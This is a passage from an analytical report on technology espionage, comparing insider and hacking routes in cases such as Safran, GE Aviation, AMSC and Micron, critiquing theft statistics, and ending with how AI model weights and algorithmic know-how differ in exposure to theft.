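The charges against the officers of Unit 61398 give a similar example from civilian industry. The indictment, published by the National Security Archive, accuses them of stealing designs for pipes and pipe supports in nuclear power plants. The designs' owner was negotiating with a Chinese company over four such plants at the time. The prosecutors say the designs would enable a competitor to "save on research and development costs". This describes a possible benefit, which is weaker than evidence that a competitor used the designs.

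Money may matter less than avoiding dead ends, which would explain why Su highlighted so many test files. An engineer who reads that a part failed under a certain load knows not to try the same thing, even if the two aircraft have little else in common. Stolen data can also help an air force that doesn't intend to copy anything, because knowing how Lockheed Martin planned to test the limits of the F-35 might help it learn how to fight the aircraft.

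In a November 2011 report, Su wrote that material on another American programme, which the court papers call only Project A, had "extremely vital significance in our country's speeding up the development" of the technology. He was trying to sell data, so his praise is poor evidence of its value. In other emails he warned the hackers that Chinese aviation companies were stingy, which suggests that the buyers did not regard the files as a shortcut to a finished aircraft, though he may also have been trying to keep the hackers' share down.

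Judging thefts one at a time may miss their combined effect. Harknett argues in *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes* that linked intrusions can serve a strategic purpose. Losing one pipe design does a company little harm, but a rival with test results and prices from dozens of firms may be able to avoid many small mistakes. Gilli and Gilli could reply that somebody still has to find the relevant page, translate it and check that it applies.

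China evidently still finds stolen data worth buying. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers*, prosecutors say two Chinese ministries "paid handsomely" for it. But the victims they list are mainly dissidents and governments, so these payments are weak evidence of the value of weapon designs.

Gilli and Gilli mostly ask whether a thief can match the original, while their critics mostly ask whether theft makes the thief's own project cheaper, so they disagree less than it seems. The Soviet bomb suggests that both can be right, since espionage probably saved time even though Soviet scientists had to check everything. The saving also grows with the skill of the people using the stolen material, so Chinese engineers who have since developed several aircraft would probably learn more from Boeing's test results than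 their colleagues could in 2010.

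## Operations that combine an insider with outside resources

China has taken longest to catch up in jet engines, and its intelligence officers worked hard to get foreign engine data. American prosecutors allege that from 2010 to 2015 one provincial branch of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, used both hackers and employees inside the target company to learn about a single engine. Su Bin, by contrast, had helped his hackers from outside Boeing.

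### Hackers and employees in the Jiangsu case

A French manufacturer with an office in Suzhou was developing a turbofan engine, the type that powers most airliners, with an American partner, while a Chinese state-owned company worked on a comparable engine. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Zhang Zhang-Gui* (2018), does not name the French firm, but Roll Call's *Underground hackers and spies helped China steal jet secrets* (2019) identifies it as Safran.

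The indictment charges ten people. Two were officers in the MSS branch for Jiangsu province: Zha Rong, a division director, and Chai Meng, a section chief. Five were hackers. Two worked for Safran in Suzhou: Tian Xi, a product manager, and Gu Gen, who managed the office's computer systems and their security. The tenth, Li Xiao, was a friend of one of the hackers and allegedly used the group's malicious software for crimes of his own.

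The hackers started with other companies. In January 2010 they got into Capstone Turbine, a gas turbine maker in Los Angeles. In May 2012 a deceptive email let them into an Arizona company that made parts for the turbofan, and they used one of its servers for the next eleven months. They also picked up new methods quickly. In August 2013 one of them sent another a news article about Syrian hackers who had broken into a company that registers web addresses. That December the group used the same method against a technology company in San Diego.

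An intelligence officer first approached Safran's staff in mid-November 2013, when he met Tian at a restaurant in Suzhou. On 27 November the officer wrote that he would bring "the horse", meaning malware, that evening. He asked Tian to take the French visitors out to dinner so that the officer could pretend to run into them. During December he asked Tian three times whether he had planted the malware.

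On 17 January 2014, Gu told the officer at a meeting that the company was warning its staff about a fake email that claimed to be from senior management. The officer asked Chai whether his people had written it, and Chai replied that they had sent one pretending to be from network management. The officer who was recruiting employees apparently did not know what the hackers were doing, although both were targeting the same company.

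Tian infected a company laptop from a USB drive on 25 January and reported, "The horse was planted this morning." In February a Safran computer contacted a web address that the hackers controlled, and American authorities alerted the French. On 26 February the officer told Chai that the French had asked Gu to look for that address in the company's records. Within hours, someone in the group deleted the address.

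Tian helped the hackers with physical access to a laptop that an outsider would have had to reach by email, and Gu could tell them what the investigators were looking for. Gu's help may have been more useful, because a hacker who has lost access can try again but usually can't tell how much the victim knows.

That September the hackers put malicious software on a Safran web page and used it to infect one of Safran's suppliers, an Oregon company that made parts for the engine. It is unclear whether Tian's USB drive had helped them reach the page, but either way the Oregon company could have done nothing about the employees in Suzhou.

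The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the charges, *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*, describes both employees as recruits of the MSS branch. No court had tested the charges when prosecutors published them. None of the ten people charged was in American custody at the time, according to Dark Reading's *DoJ charges 10 Chinese nationals in elaborate cyberespionage case*. The allegations about Safran have better support than the rest because they came up again at the trial of another officer, Xu Yanjun.

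### Xu Yanjun and the GE engineer

Xu was probably the unnamed officer in the restaurant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* reports that, according to evidence at his trial, he had recruited insiders at the French firm's Chinese facility. He told one of them to plant malware on the work computer of a French employee who often visited, hoping to reach the company's network in France. He later gave instructions to destroy the malware.

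Xu also invited foreign engineers to give talks in China. *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (2024), a decision by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, describes this method. Xu called himself Qu Hui, claimed to work for a provincial science association, and paid his guests' travel costs and a fee. His targets worked for Honeywell, Boeing, Safran and other aviation companies. Zha and Chai, the two officers in the Jiangsu indictment, helped him recruit them.

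Chinese aviation experts met Xu before each guest's visit to discuss the technology he wanted. They talked to the guest during the trip, then judged how valuable the information was and what to ask for next. Su Bin had done similar work for his hackers, but these experts could also question the person who had done the engineering. Meanwhile, Xu and his colleagues copied or hacked computers in the guests' hotel rooms while other officers took the guests to dinner. An engineer who thought he was only giving a lecture could also have his files stolen, which made him an unwitting insider.

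In March 2017, a man claiming to run a Nanjing university's international exchange office sent an invitation on LinkedIn to a GE Aviation engineer who specialised in composite fan blades. The Justice Department says no other company had duplicated the fan module GE built with such blades. The engineer warned his host that he could not discuss proprietary information, but did not tell GE about the invitation. Before leaving, he copied five export-controlled training documents to his own computer without permission. After giving a talk in May, he received $3,500, which he understood to have come from "Qu Hui".

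The FBI interviewed the engineer that November, and he agreed to cooperate in return for a promise not to prosecute him. In January 2018 Xu asked for details of the system's specification and design process, and with GE's help the engineer sent a two-page document with a warning about proprietary information. In February Xu wanted a copy of the file directory on the engineer's work laptop. Xu then asked him to copy the files to a portable drive before bringing the laptop to Europe.

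Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, when he came to meet the engineer. He was carrying $7,000 in envelopes and blank memory cards. The police also found a photograph of a handwritten note with detailed questions and a diagram about GE's fan blades. Somebody with technical knowledge had presumably prepared the questions. If the meeting had gone as Xu planned, the operation would have combined an insider with outside specialists who helped decide what to take.

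An American jury convicted Xu on all four counts in November 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison a year later. The judge had to estimate the harm Xu had intended. Probation officers suggested $65 million to $150 million, based on GE's estimate that developing an engine costs $107 million. Xu's lawyers proposed zero, arguing that any future loss was speculative. The judge assumed that a Chinese competitor would take 1 percent of GE's business for one year, which gave about $50 million. That figure is cautious if a copy would have worked, but it assumes that China could have built the blades from what Xu obtained.

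The appeal court upheld Xu's conviction and sentence in August 2024. President Biden granted him clemency that November in a prisoner swap that brought three Americans home from China, Fox News reported.

### Companies that recruit the engineer

A company without the help of an intelligence service can still offer an insider a better job. Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine maker, bought software from the American firm AMSC to control the flow of electricity from its turbines to the grid. By March 2011, Sinovel had contracts with AMSC for more than $800 million in products and services.

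The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group* describes how Sinovel avoided paying AMSC. Two Sinovel managers persuaded Dejan Karabasevic, who headed the automation engineering department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, to leave his job, join Sinovel and bring AMSC's software with him. On 7 March 2011 he secretly downloaded the source code from a computer in Wisconsin to one in Austria. Sinovel then installed software compiled from it in several turbines in Massachusetts. The turbines' location helped American investigators, as did the companies that had built them there.

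The theft of AMSC's code worked so well because Sinovel already had everything else. It built turbines, knew how they behaved, and had run AMSC's software on them for years as a paying customer. Libya got very little out of a much larger purchase of centrifuge parts because it had no comparable experience.

When prosecutors announced the charges in 2013, they put AMSC's loss at more than $800 million, about the value of the contracts. The court later found a loss of more than $550 million. AMSC also lost over $1 billion in shareholder value and almost 700 jobs, more than half its workforce. The effects of the theft are hard to separate from those of losing a very large customer, since Sinovel could have stopped buying without stealing anything. But Sinovel would then have needed another supplier, which the stolen code made unnecessary.

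A jury in Wisconsin convicted Sinovel in January 2018. The court imposed the maximum fine of $1.5 million, and Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, about a tenth of the loss the court found. The two managers lived in China, and Karabasevic lived in Serbia.

Three former employees of the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, an American memory chip company, moved to United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese chipmaker. American prosecutors accused them and UMC of stealing Micron's methods of making DRAM, the main working memory in computers, and passing those methods to Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company. Micron had already sued UMC in California in December 2017. A month later UMC and Jinhua sued Micron in China over patents, according to TIPLO's *Micron and UMC announced global settlement of trade secret theft dispute*.

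UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in October 2020, paid a $60 million fine and agreed to help prosecute Jinhua (U.S. Department of Justice, *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*). A year later it settled with Micron for an undisclosed sum (UMC, 2021). Micron and Jinhua settled in December 2023, according to TrendForce (*Micron and Fujian Jinhua Reach Global Settlement Concerning IP Theft Lawsuits*, 2023). Micron told Tom's Hardware that the two companies had dismissed all litigation between them (*Chinese chipmaker defeats US DOJ espionage charges*).

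The criminal case against Jinhua continued without Micron's lawsuit. In February 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney found Jinhua not guilty because prosecutors had failed to prove that it misappropriated Micron's data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. UMC had admitted theft, so the acquittal does not rule out a loss to Micron. But the case did not prove theft by the Chinese state, which the original charges had alleged.

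Suppliers may also want a chipmaker's secrets. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former employees of TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, over secrets from its two-nanometre process, its most advanced at the time. One had left for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells equipment to TSMC. Prosecutors alleged that he asked former colleagues for confidential documents so that his new employer could improve its machines and win TSMC's business. If that is right, he was already an outsider when he asked and relied on friendships he had made at TSMC.

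South Korean prosecutors have brought several cases over memory-chip engineers who moved to Chinese companies. In a December 2025 case, they alleged that a former Samsung researcher had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps into a notebook by hand before joining the Chinese memory maker CXMT. Software that looks for unusual downloads would not have detected handwritten copying.

### Employees placed from the start

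Xu also managed an agent who tried to become an insider. Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, formally became an MSS agent in January 2014 and gathered background reports on people Xu might recruit. In May 2016 he joined the US Army through a programme for foreigners with scarce skills such as fluent Chinese. He planned to get citizenship quickly and then a top-secret clearance. A jury convicted him in September 2022, and he went home in the same prisoner swap as Xu.

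Placing an agent this way takes years, and Ji never got the clearance. North Korea has found a quicker method in remote work. Its IT workers apply for jobs at foreign companies under stolen or borrowed identities, and much of their pay goes to the government. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison for helping them. She had kept employers' laptops in her Arizona home so that workers abroad appeared to be in the United States. Prosecutors said more than 300 companies had hired people through the scheme.

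Most of these workers seem to want wages more than secrets, but they get the same access as someone who wants secrets. In another 2025 case, American prosecutors alleged that someone overseas had used such a job to reach export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor.

Remote workers hired under stolen identities count as insiders because the people who controlled access let them in, as happened with A. Q. Khan at Almelo. But the employer never meets them, and they connect remotely from abroad, much as a hacker would. Ordinary vetting helps little, because a background check on a stolen identity examines the wrong person. The employer first has to verify that the applicant is who they claim to be.

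### How a database would record these cases

A database that allows only one label per case would simplify most of this history. The table gives the label a coder would probably choose.

| Case | Likely label | What the label hides |
|---|---|---|
| Safran in Suzhou | Insider, if the coder goes by who planted the software; external, if by who controlled it | The same MSS branch used employees and hackers against the company at the same time |
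| The Arizona and Oregon suppliers | External | The hackers' sponsor had recruits at the company that the suppliers worked for |
| Xu's guests in Chinese hotels | External | The officers had invited the engineers and questioned them as well as copying their computers |
| GE Aviation | Insider, attempted | Xu chose the engineer and had expert help with his questions |
| AMSC | Insider | The idea came from a customer |
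| Micron | Insider | UMC admitted theft, but a court acquitted the alleged Chinese beneficiary |
| TSMC | Insider | The person who allegedly asked for the documents already worked for a supplier |
| Samsung | Insider | The new employer may have gained the researcher's skill along with the notes |
| North Korean IT workers | Insider, or external where the coder treats them as state hackers | The workers had a valid login but a false identity |

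Prosecutors also influence how cases are labeled, because they charge the crimes they can prove, and hacking charges need different evidence from charges of trade secret theft. The Safran operation appears in both the hacking indictment and the case against Xu, so a careless researcher could count it twice, once under each label.

The rule used here classifies Karabasevic by whether he still had authorised access on the day of the download. Prosecutors described him as a former employee of AMSC's subsidiary, which was true when they charged him in 2013, so a coder who relied on the charges alone might record him as an outsider.

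### Can a sponsor switch routes?

Strictly, substitution means that a sponsor tries one route, fails, and turns to the other. CrowdStrike, an American security company, made roughly this claim about the Jiangsu operation. *Building China's Comac C919 airplane involved a lot of hacking, report says* summarises the claim as follows. The hackers usually got in without inside help, and in the rare cases when they couldn't, an officer recruited a Chinese employee of the target to plant the hackers' software, usually from a USB drive.

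The indictment fits this account only partly. Prosecutors list the use of employees as one of seven intrusion tactics that the group used "alone or in combination", alongside deceptive emails and infected web pages. The officer had offered Tian the software in November, and the hackers' fake email was still worrying Safran in January, so the branch was using both routes that winter. Perhaps earlier emails had failed and the officers then approached Tian while the hackers kept trying, or they may equally have wanted two chances from the start. In either case, blocking the emails would not have been enough to protect Safran.

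Recruiting employees is slower and riskier than hacking. Tian took about ten weeks to plant the software after his first recorded meeting with the officer, and needed several reminders. Police caught Xu because he travelled to Belgium to meet a source, whereas CrowdStrike expected that many of the hackers would never go to prison, according to Roll Call. A sponsor with both options would probably try hacking first, unless it wanted something only an insider could provide.

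Insiders and hacking can substitute for each other fairly well when the goal is to steal files. Tian's USB drive and a successful phishing email would both have put the same sort of malware on Safran's computers. The centrifuge cases suggest that hacking is a much worse substitute for an insider when the goal is to acquire skill. A company that became very hard to hack might therefore see more approaches to its engineers. If it watched its engineers closely instead, it might lose files over the network but keep more of its unwritten knowledge.

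The commercial cases offer little evidence that sponsors switch from insiders to hacking. Sinovel's managers had a trusted contact at their supplier, AMSC, and nothing suggests that they could have hacked the company if he had refused to help. For a sponsor like that, closing the insider route may well end the attempt. North Korea, by contrast, has both skilled hackers and people who can pass a job interview, but its workers mostly apply wherever they can earn a salary, so their targets are weak evidence of how it would pursue a particular secret.

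The cases therefore support the claim that a capable sponsor, with both hackers and recruiters, can substitute hacking for recruiting an insider, or the reverse, when the secret is in files. The sponsor must want the particular technology enough to keep trying, and the substitution takes some time and adds some risk.

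## What counts of known cases can and cannot show

Some statistics suggest that insiders steal more secrets than hackers do, and others suggest the opposite. *A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in Federal Courts* (Almeling, Snyder and colleagues, 2011) found that current or former employees were involved in more than half of American federal trade secret cases, and unrelated outsiders in fewer than a tenth. But Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study of stolen and exposed data, attributes 88% of breaches to outsiders.

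Two other counts often come up in the same argument. In Hobbs and Moran's record of nuclear thefts, insiders had a part in every known case. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington keeps a list of Chinese espionage cases against the United States. The list covers 2000 to 2023, according to EESC, a Lithuanian research centre.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Who counts as an insider | Headline share |
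|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almeling and colleagues | 394 written decisions by federal district courts on trade secrets | 1950 to 2008 | Current and former employees, and anyone they assisted | Employees: 52% up to 2007, 59% in 2008 |
| Hobbs and Moran | Openly reported thefts of weapons-usable nuclear material | Cases known by 2015 | People with access to the site | Insiders had a part in all of them |
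| CSIS | 224 publicly reported incidents of Chinese espionage against the United States | 2000 to 2023 | No such category | 46% involved hacking |
| Verizon | More than 22,000 confirmed data breaches in 145 countries | November 2024 to October 2025 | Current staff, contractors and interns, including those who make mistakes | 88% external, 12% internal |

These figures count different things, namely lawsuits, cases of missing uranium, spying campaigns and data breaches, so they don't contradict each other. None of them directly measures what share of stolen know-how leaves through insiders.

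### Who ends up in court

Almeling and four co-authors, all lawyers at one firm, searched for federal district court opinions that used the phrase "trade secret" at least three times. They read a random quarter of the opinions from 1950 to 2007 and all of those from 2008, and kept the cases in which the court had decided a substantive question of trade secret law. The alleged taker was a business partner in 40% of the earlier cases and 31% of those from 2008, and an unrelated third party in only 3% and 9%. A companion study of state courts gave a similar result, with employees or business partners as the alleged takers in 93% of cases, according to the employment law firm Littler.

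The share of insiders, as defined here, could be well above the share of employees. A business partner may be a contractor with a pass to the building, or a licensee who has received confidential drawings. If most partners were insiders, the insider share would approach nine-tenths. However, about half of the cases involved customer lists or other business information, which has little to do with making a technology work.

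Almeling and colleagues concluded that companies should concentrate on employees and business partners, and that fears of foreign spies and hackers may be overblown. The second conclusion doesn't follow from their figures because, as they acknowledge, many thefts never become disputes, many disputes never reach court, and many lawsuits end without a written decision.

Thefts by unknown hackers are especially likely to go uncounted. A company whose engineer has joined a competitor knows the engineer's name and new employer, and often which files the engineer downloaded. But a company that finds an intruder on its network may never learn who it was, and a civil suit is unlikely to achieve much if the intruder works for a foreign intelligence service. The low figure for unrelated third parties is therefore roughly what one would expect even if hackers were stealing a great deal.

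The number of lawsuits is also a poor guide to the number of thefts. Companies filed more than 1,500 federal trade secret suits in 2025, a record. LexisNexis' *tracking trends in trade secret litigation* links recent cases partly to employees changing jobs more often and partly to the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 law that made it easier to sue in federal court. Such a law could increase the number of suits even if thefts did not increase.

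### Why nuclear material is different

Of the four records, the nuclear one is the most skewed towards insiders, and the thefts that nobody has discovered were probably by insiders too. To get uranium out of a guarded building, an outsider without inside help would need to break in, which guards are fairly likely to notice, while an insider such as Leonid Smirnov can take a little at a time.

A hacker in another country can copy a centrifuge drawing and leave the original in place, so a careful stocktake, which can reveal missing uranium, can't reveal the copying. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence about who steals uranium but very weak evidence about who steals drawings.

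People who cite nuclear insider cases also tend to mix several kinds of crime. Camp and Williams, in *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, examined seven cases at nuclear and radiological sites. Only Smirnov set out to steal weapons-usable material. Two of the other cases were sabotage, and the rest involved low-enriched uranium, isotopes with industrial uses, and a piece of gold contaminated with plutonium. Three of the seven followed pay cuts caused by the collapse of the Soviet Union, so they may not be typical of other times and places.

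### Ten spies and seven nuclear insiders

Camp and Williams, who work at Sandia National Laboratories, wanted to know whether nuclear sites could learn from espionage cases, because so few nuclear cases are public. They were not trying to estimate how common insiders are. They explain that nuclear facilities may hide security incidents to avoid embarrassment, and that the industry has no forum for sharing them like those it has for accidents. By contrast, researchers can study more than 150 American espionage cases since 1947.

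They chose ten spies who were active between 1941 and 2001 and asked seven questions about each:

1. What position did the person hold?
2. What was the motive?
3. How did the spying begin?
4. How did the person get the information?
5. Did colleagues report anything suspicious?
6. Which security measures failed or worked?
7. How did investigators proceed?

In a comparison that used much the same questions for ten spies and seven nuclear insiders, money was a motive for seven of the spies and five of the insiders. Most people in both groups used access that their ordinary jobs gave them.

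The "seven of ten" figure cannot be generalized to all spies, because Camp and Williams picked the ten cases, with the help of counterintelligence professionals, for the range of lessons they offered. One of the ten, Boris Morros, was a Hollywood producer with no access to classified information, so he was not an insider under the definition used here. The nuclear cases also cannot show what share of thefts insiders commit, because the collection included only insider cases.

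The comparison is more useful for showing how insiders escape notice. Glenn Souther, a US Navy photographer, began spying for the Soviet Union in 1980. His former wife reported him in 1982, but investigators didn't take her seriously, and by 1984 he was working at a top-secret naval facility. He defected after investigators interviewed him in 1986. In 2014, someone at the Doel 4 nuclear power plant in Belgium opened an emergency oil drain valve and concealed it. Investigators have never identified the person.

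Camp and Williams also point out that security programmes that look for unusual behaviour may miss an insider doing ordinary work. Counts of known cases may therefore leave out many insiders as well as many hackers.

### What CSIS counts as an incident

The CSIS list is closer to the question, since it covers deliberate spying by a single country. Of the 224 incidents, 54% involved commercial technology and 29% military technology. Hacking was involved in 46%, but the rest cannot all be attributed to insiders, because they include attempts to buy military equipment and to influence politics. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report by the American technology policy institute ITIF, adds technology transfer disguised as collaboration, which a split between hackers and insiders would miss.

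The figures on who did the spying also don't show how often insiders were involved. Where CSIS could identify the actor and intent, 49% of incidents directly involved Chinese military or government employees, 41% involved private Chinese citizens, and 10% involved people who were not Chinese, usually Americans recruited by Chinese officials. A government employee may be a hacker or an officer who recruits engineers. A private citizen may work for the target or, like Su Bin, have no access to it.

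CSIS also leaves out more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits by American companies against Chinese entities. If employees took part in only a quarter of those, they would add about 300 insider cases, more than all the incidents on the list.

The CSIS count also depends on how CSIS groups incidents. Three entries describe hacking campaigns against 115, 72 and at least 48 organisations. If no organisation appears twice, these campaigns had at least 235 victims, more than the number of incidents on the whole list. Each campaign is still one entry, the same as the case of a woman who tried to leave the country with Motorola documents. The list also seems to include some hacking cases twice. Nearly identical entries about stolen Space Shuttle data appear under April 2005 and April 2006, and the same attacks on 23 gas pipeline companies appear under June 2012 and February 2013.

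The shares have shifted as the list has grown. CSIS's *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022), an earlier edition with 152 incidents, put private Chinese citizens at 30% of actors, compared with 41% in the later edition. CSIS describes its list as probably incomplete and "more anecdotal than we would like". It also says the rise in cases after 2009 may partly reflect greater public attention and a government more willing to name China.

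### Verizon's espionage cases

Verizon has far more cases than anyone else, from almost a hundred contributors including investigators, insurers and police forces. But most of its breaches have nothing to do with sensitive technology. Ransomware, which criminals use to lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, played a part in 48% of all its breaches. These attacks are hard to miss because the criminals announce themselves, while a spy who has broken into a network tries to keep the victim from finding out. Verizon collected many cases in bulk from ransomware groups' own disclosures, and it suspects that the groups invent some of their victims.

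The 12% for internal actors includes honest mistakes, such as sending a document to the wrong person. Deliberate misuse of access accounted for just under 4% of breaches, or 766 cases. Among the misuse cases where Verizon gives a motive, 60% were for convenience, for example when an employee emailed company data to a personal account to work from home.

*Verizon DBIR 2026*, by the security company PT Security, reports that espionage was a motive in 13% of all breaches. Verizon puts the share at 12% for system intrusions, which are the more complex attacks by outsiders, and at 4% for deliberate misuse by insiders. If those shares applied to every breach in each category, there would be about 1,650 espionage cases among the intrusions and about 31 among the insider cases, a ratio of more than fifty to one.

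The ratio of intrusions to insider cases is much lower if the cases are sorted by what was taken. Verizon reports that 13% of the intrusions and 27% of the insider cases exposed data it labels "Secrets". On the same assumption, that is about 1,790 intrusions and 207 insider cases, or roughly nine to one. Part of the difference between the two ratios may come from how motives are recorded. An engineer who takes designs to a better-paid job may be recorded as financially motivated, while a state hacker who steals the same designs is recorded as motivated by espionage.

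Both ratios are rough because Verizon does not know the motive or the type of data in every case. Verizon also cautions that changes in its contributors, and in what they can detect, may explain some of the recent decline in insider misuse. It recommends reviewing the recent activity of people who resign from sensitive jobs, a check that has exposed many breaches in its dataset. This suggests that known insider cases overrepresent people who were leaving.

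### A worked example

Suppose a researcher finds ninety known cases of insider theft and thirty known intrusions in an industry. Insider theft is three times as common as intrusion only if both are equally likely to become known.

To estimate the true number, the researcher has to divide the known cases by the share that come to light. If that share is 60% for insider cases and 10% for intrusions, there were 150 insider cases (90 ÷ 0.6) and 300 intrusions (30 ÷ 0.1), so intrusions were twice as common, although fewer of them are known. The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumed shares.

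| Insider cases that come to light | Intrusions that come to light | True insider cases | True intrusions | Insider cases to intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 150 | 50 | 3 to 1 |
| 60% | 20% | 150 | 150 | 1 to 1 |
| 60% | 10% | 150 | 300 | 1 to 2 |
| 20% | 40% | 450 | 75 | 6 to 1 |

Given these counts, intrusions are actually more common than insider cases if an insider case is more than three times as likely to come to light. A difference that large seems plausible for commercial theft by employees who leave for a competitor, since their old employer often knows where to look.

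It is much less plausible for spies who stay in their jobs, like those security officers missed at wartime Los Alamos. For these spies, the last row may be closer to the truth than the third. Nobody can measure the shares directly, because nobody knows how many thefts remain hidden. Where there are very few known cases, as with AI know-how, researchers have asked experts to rate the routes instead.

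The counts also depend on how researchers classify thefts that involve both insiders and outsiders. Suppose outside hackers also broke into the network in 20 of the 90 insider cases. Reclassifying those 20 as outsider cases would change the known count from 90 insider and 30 outsider cases to 70 and 50. Almeling and colleagues would have counted all 20 as insider cases, because they put any case in which an employee had helped into the employee category.

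Even the true numbers would not show which route did more harm. If the average insider case in the example did four times as much damage as the average intrusion, the 150 insider cases would do twice as much total damage as the 300 intrusions. An average can also hide a few very large losses. Klaus Fuchs would count as one case in any database, as would an employee who took a customer list. Rank is not a reliable guide to damage either, since Camp and Williams found no direct link between a spy's level of authority and the severity of the consequences.

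### The W88 and Wen Ho Lee

Sometimes a government knows that it has lost a secret but cannot establish how. In 1995 a Chinese man approached the CIA unasked and handed over a collection of documents. One, dated 1988, contained classified information about the W88 warhead used on America's Trident II submarine missiles. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent him, but China's reason for revealing what it knew remains unclear.

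American analysts agreed that China had obtained secret information about the W88 warhead, but nobody has publicly established how. Los Alamos designed the warhead, but other laboratories, military offices and contractors also held information about it. In April 1999 an American intelligence assessment concluded that China's progress in nuclear weapons had drawn on espionage, contacts with foreign scientists, publications, press leaks and its own research. The analysts could not determine how much each had contributed.

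The Energy Department had nevertheless focused its inquiry on Los Alamos, and in particular on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American who worked there on computer programs for weapon design. There were reasons to look at him, since he had travelled to China in the 1980s and in 1982 had telephoned another scientist whom the FBI suspected of espionage. But neither fact was evidence that the W88 information had come from Los Alamos, let alone from him.

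The laboratory dismissed Lee in March 1999, two days after the New York Times reported on a suspected spy there. Investigators then discovered that he had copied weapon design programs and data to an unsecured computer network and portable tapes. That was a serious breach of security, but it did not explain the loss of the W88 information. Prosecutors charged him with 59 offences in December, but not with passing that information to China.

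Lee spent nine months in jail awaiting trial, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling national defence information, and prosecutors dropped the rest. The judge, James Parker, apologised for how the government had held him. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid him about $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over leaks to the press.

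Investigators may have treated Lee's background as more suspicious than it was. In its later survey, CSIS concluded that Chinese nationality helps predict espionage but Chinese descent does not, and that Americans of Chinese descent are very unlikely to be recruited. The survey is too incomplete to prove either claim, but it does not support treating ancestry as a clue.

A researcher compiling a database in early 1999 might well have recorded the W88 warhead case as an insider theft from Los Alamos, but the correct entry is still "unknown". Researchers often leave unknown cases out when they calculate percentages, so their published figures describe only the thefts that someone has explained.

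The early focus on Lee also delayed the search for other explanations. The FBI opened its investigation of him in 1996 but did not widen the search to other laboratories, military offices and contractors until September 1999.

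## Why AI model weights and AI know-how are exposed differently

If a company's AI know-how leaked, the source might be as hard to trace as that of the W88 leak, because the know-how is spread across people, messages, documents and code. Model weights are easier to keep track of because they form one very large file, which a company can keep on a few servers and monitor.

RAND calls the know-how algorithmic insights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide it into three groups. Some insights improve training itself, such as a better architecture (the structure a developer chooses before training starts) or a better way to clean data. Others improve a model after its main training, usually at low cost. The third group makes finished models cheaper to run or gets better answers from them.

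### Limits on outgoing data

Suppose, for illustration, that a model's weights take up one terabyte and the only way out of the building is a connection limited to 10 megabits a second. A terabyte is 8 million megabits, so copying the weights takes 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days. Sending a one-page description of a training technique over the same connection takes about two thousandths of a second. The table shows what happens if the company lowers the limit.

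| Limit on outgoing data | Weights (1 terabyte) | Training code (50,000 lines, 2 megabytes) | One-page description (3 kilobytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 1.6 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 16 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 0.1 megabits a second | 2.5 years | Under 3 minutes | 0.2 seconds |

At the lowest limit, someone would probably notice the theft of the weights before it finished, or the model would be out of date by then. The same limit hardly delays a thief who wants the code, and it has no effect on an employee who remembers the one-page description.

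RAND (2024) considered weights practical to protect partly because of their size. The largest models already took up terabytes, and RAND expected them to grow. The report's fourth security level includes hardware-enforced limits on output, so an intruder who has taken over the software can't simply switch them off.

Such limits can work because few people need to copy the weights. Customers only need the model's answers, and most staff can use the model through software that never shows them the whole file. But engineers trying to improve a training method have to read and understand it.

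Limits on outgoing data do not stop every theft of weights. A busy service sends out a lot of text, which could hide a slow leak, and someone inside the data centre might carry off a storage device. A rival can also use distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. This produces an imitation rather than a copy, but the answers leave through the normal service. RAND's 2024 list of attacks includes distillation, and one of its countermeasures is to cap the number of queries made with the same credentials.

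Lisa Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants to make the highest level of protection available to American AI companies. In a talk (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*), she called algorithmic secrets "a much harder payload to secure", because a secret can be just a couple of lines of code.

### What a thief can do with each

Weights are valuable because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments a language model processes). These figures are old, but they show how much a thief saves by not having to train the model.

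A thief who has the weights still needs to know the model's architecture and have computers to run it. RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights, and that a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights file. Thiergart adds that whoever holds the weights can remove the safety training the developer gave the model before release.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' example of a stolen insight is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the method before its inventors published it could have made every language model they trained afterwards more useful, though the theft would not have given them a working model.

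From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen technique that halves the computing power needed therefore gives the thief a head start of very roughly eight months at that average pace. The head start is smaller if the thief would soon have found the same idea independently.

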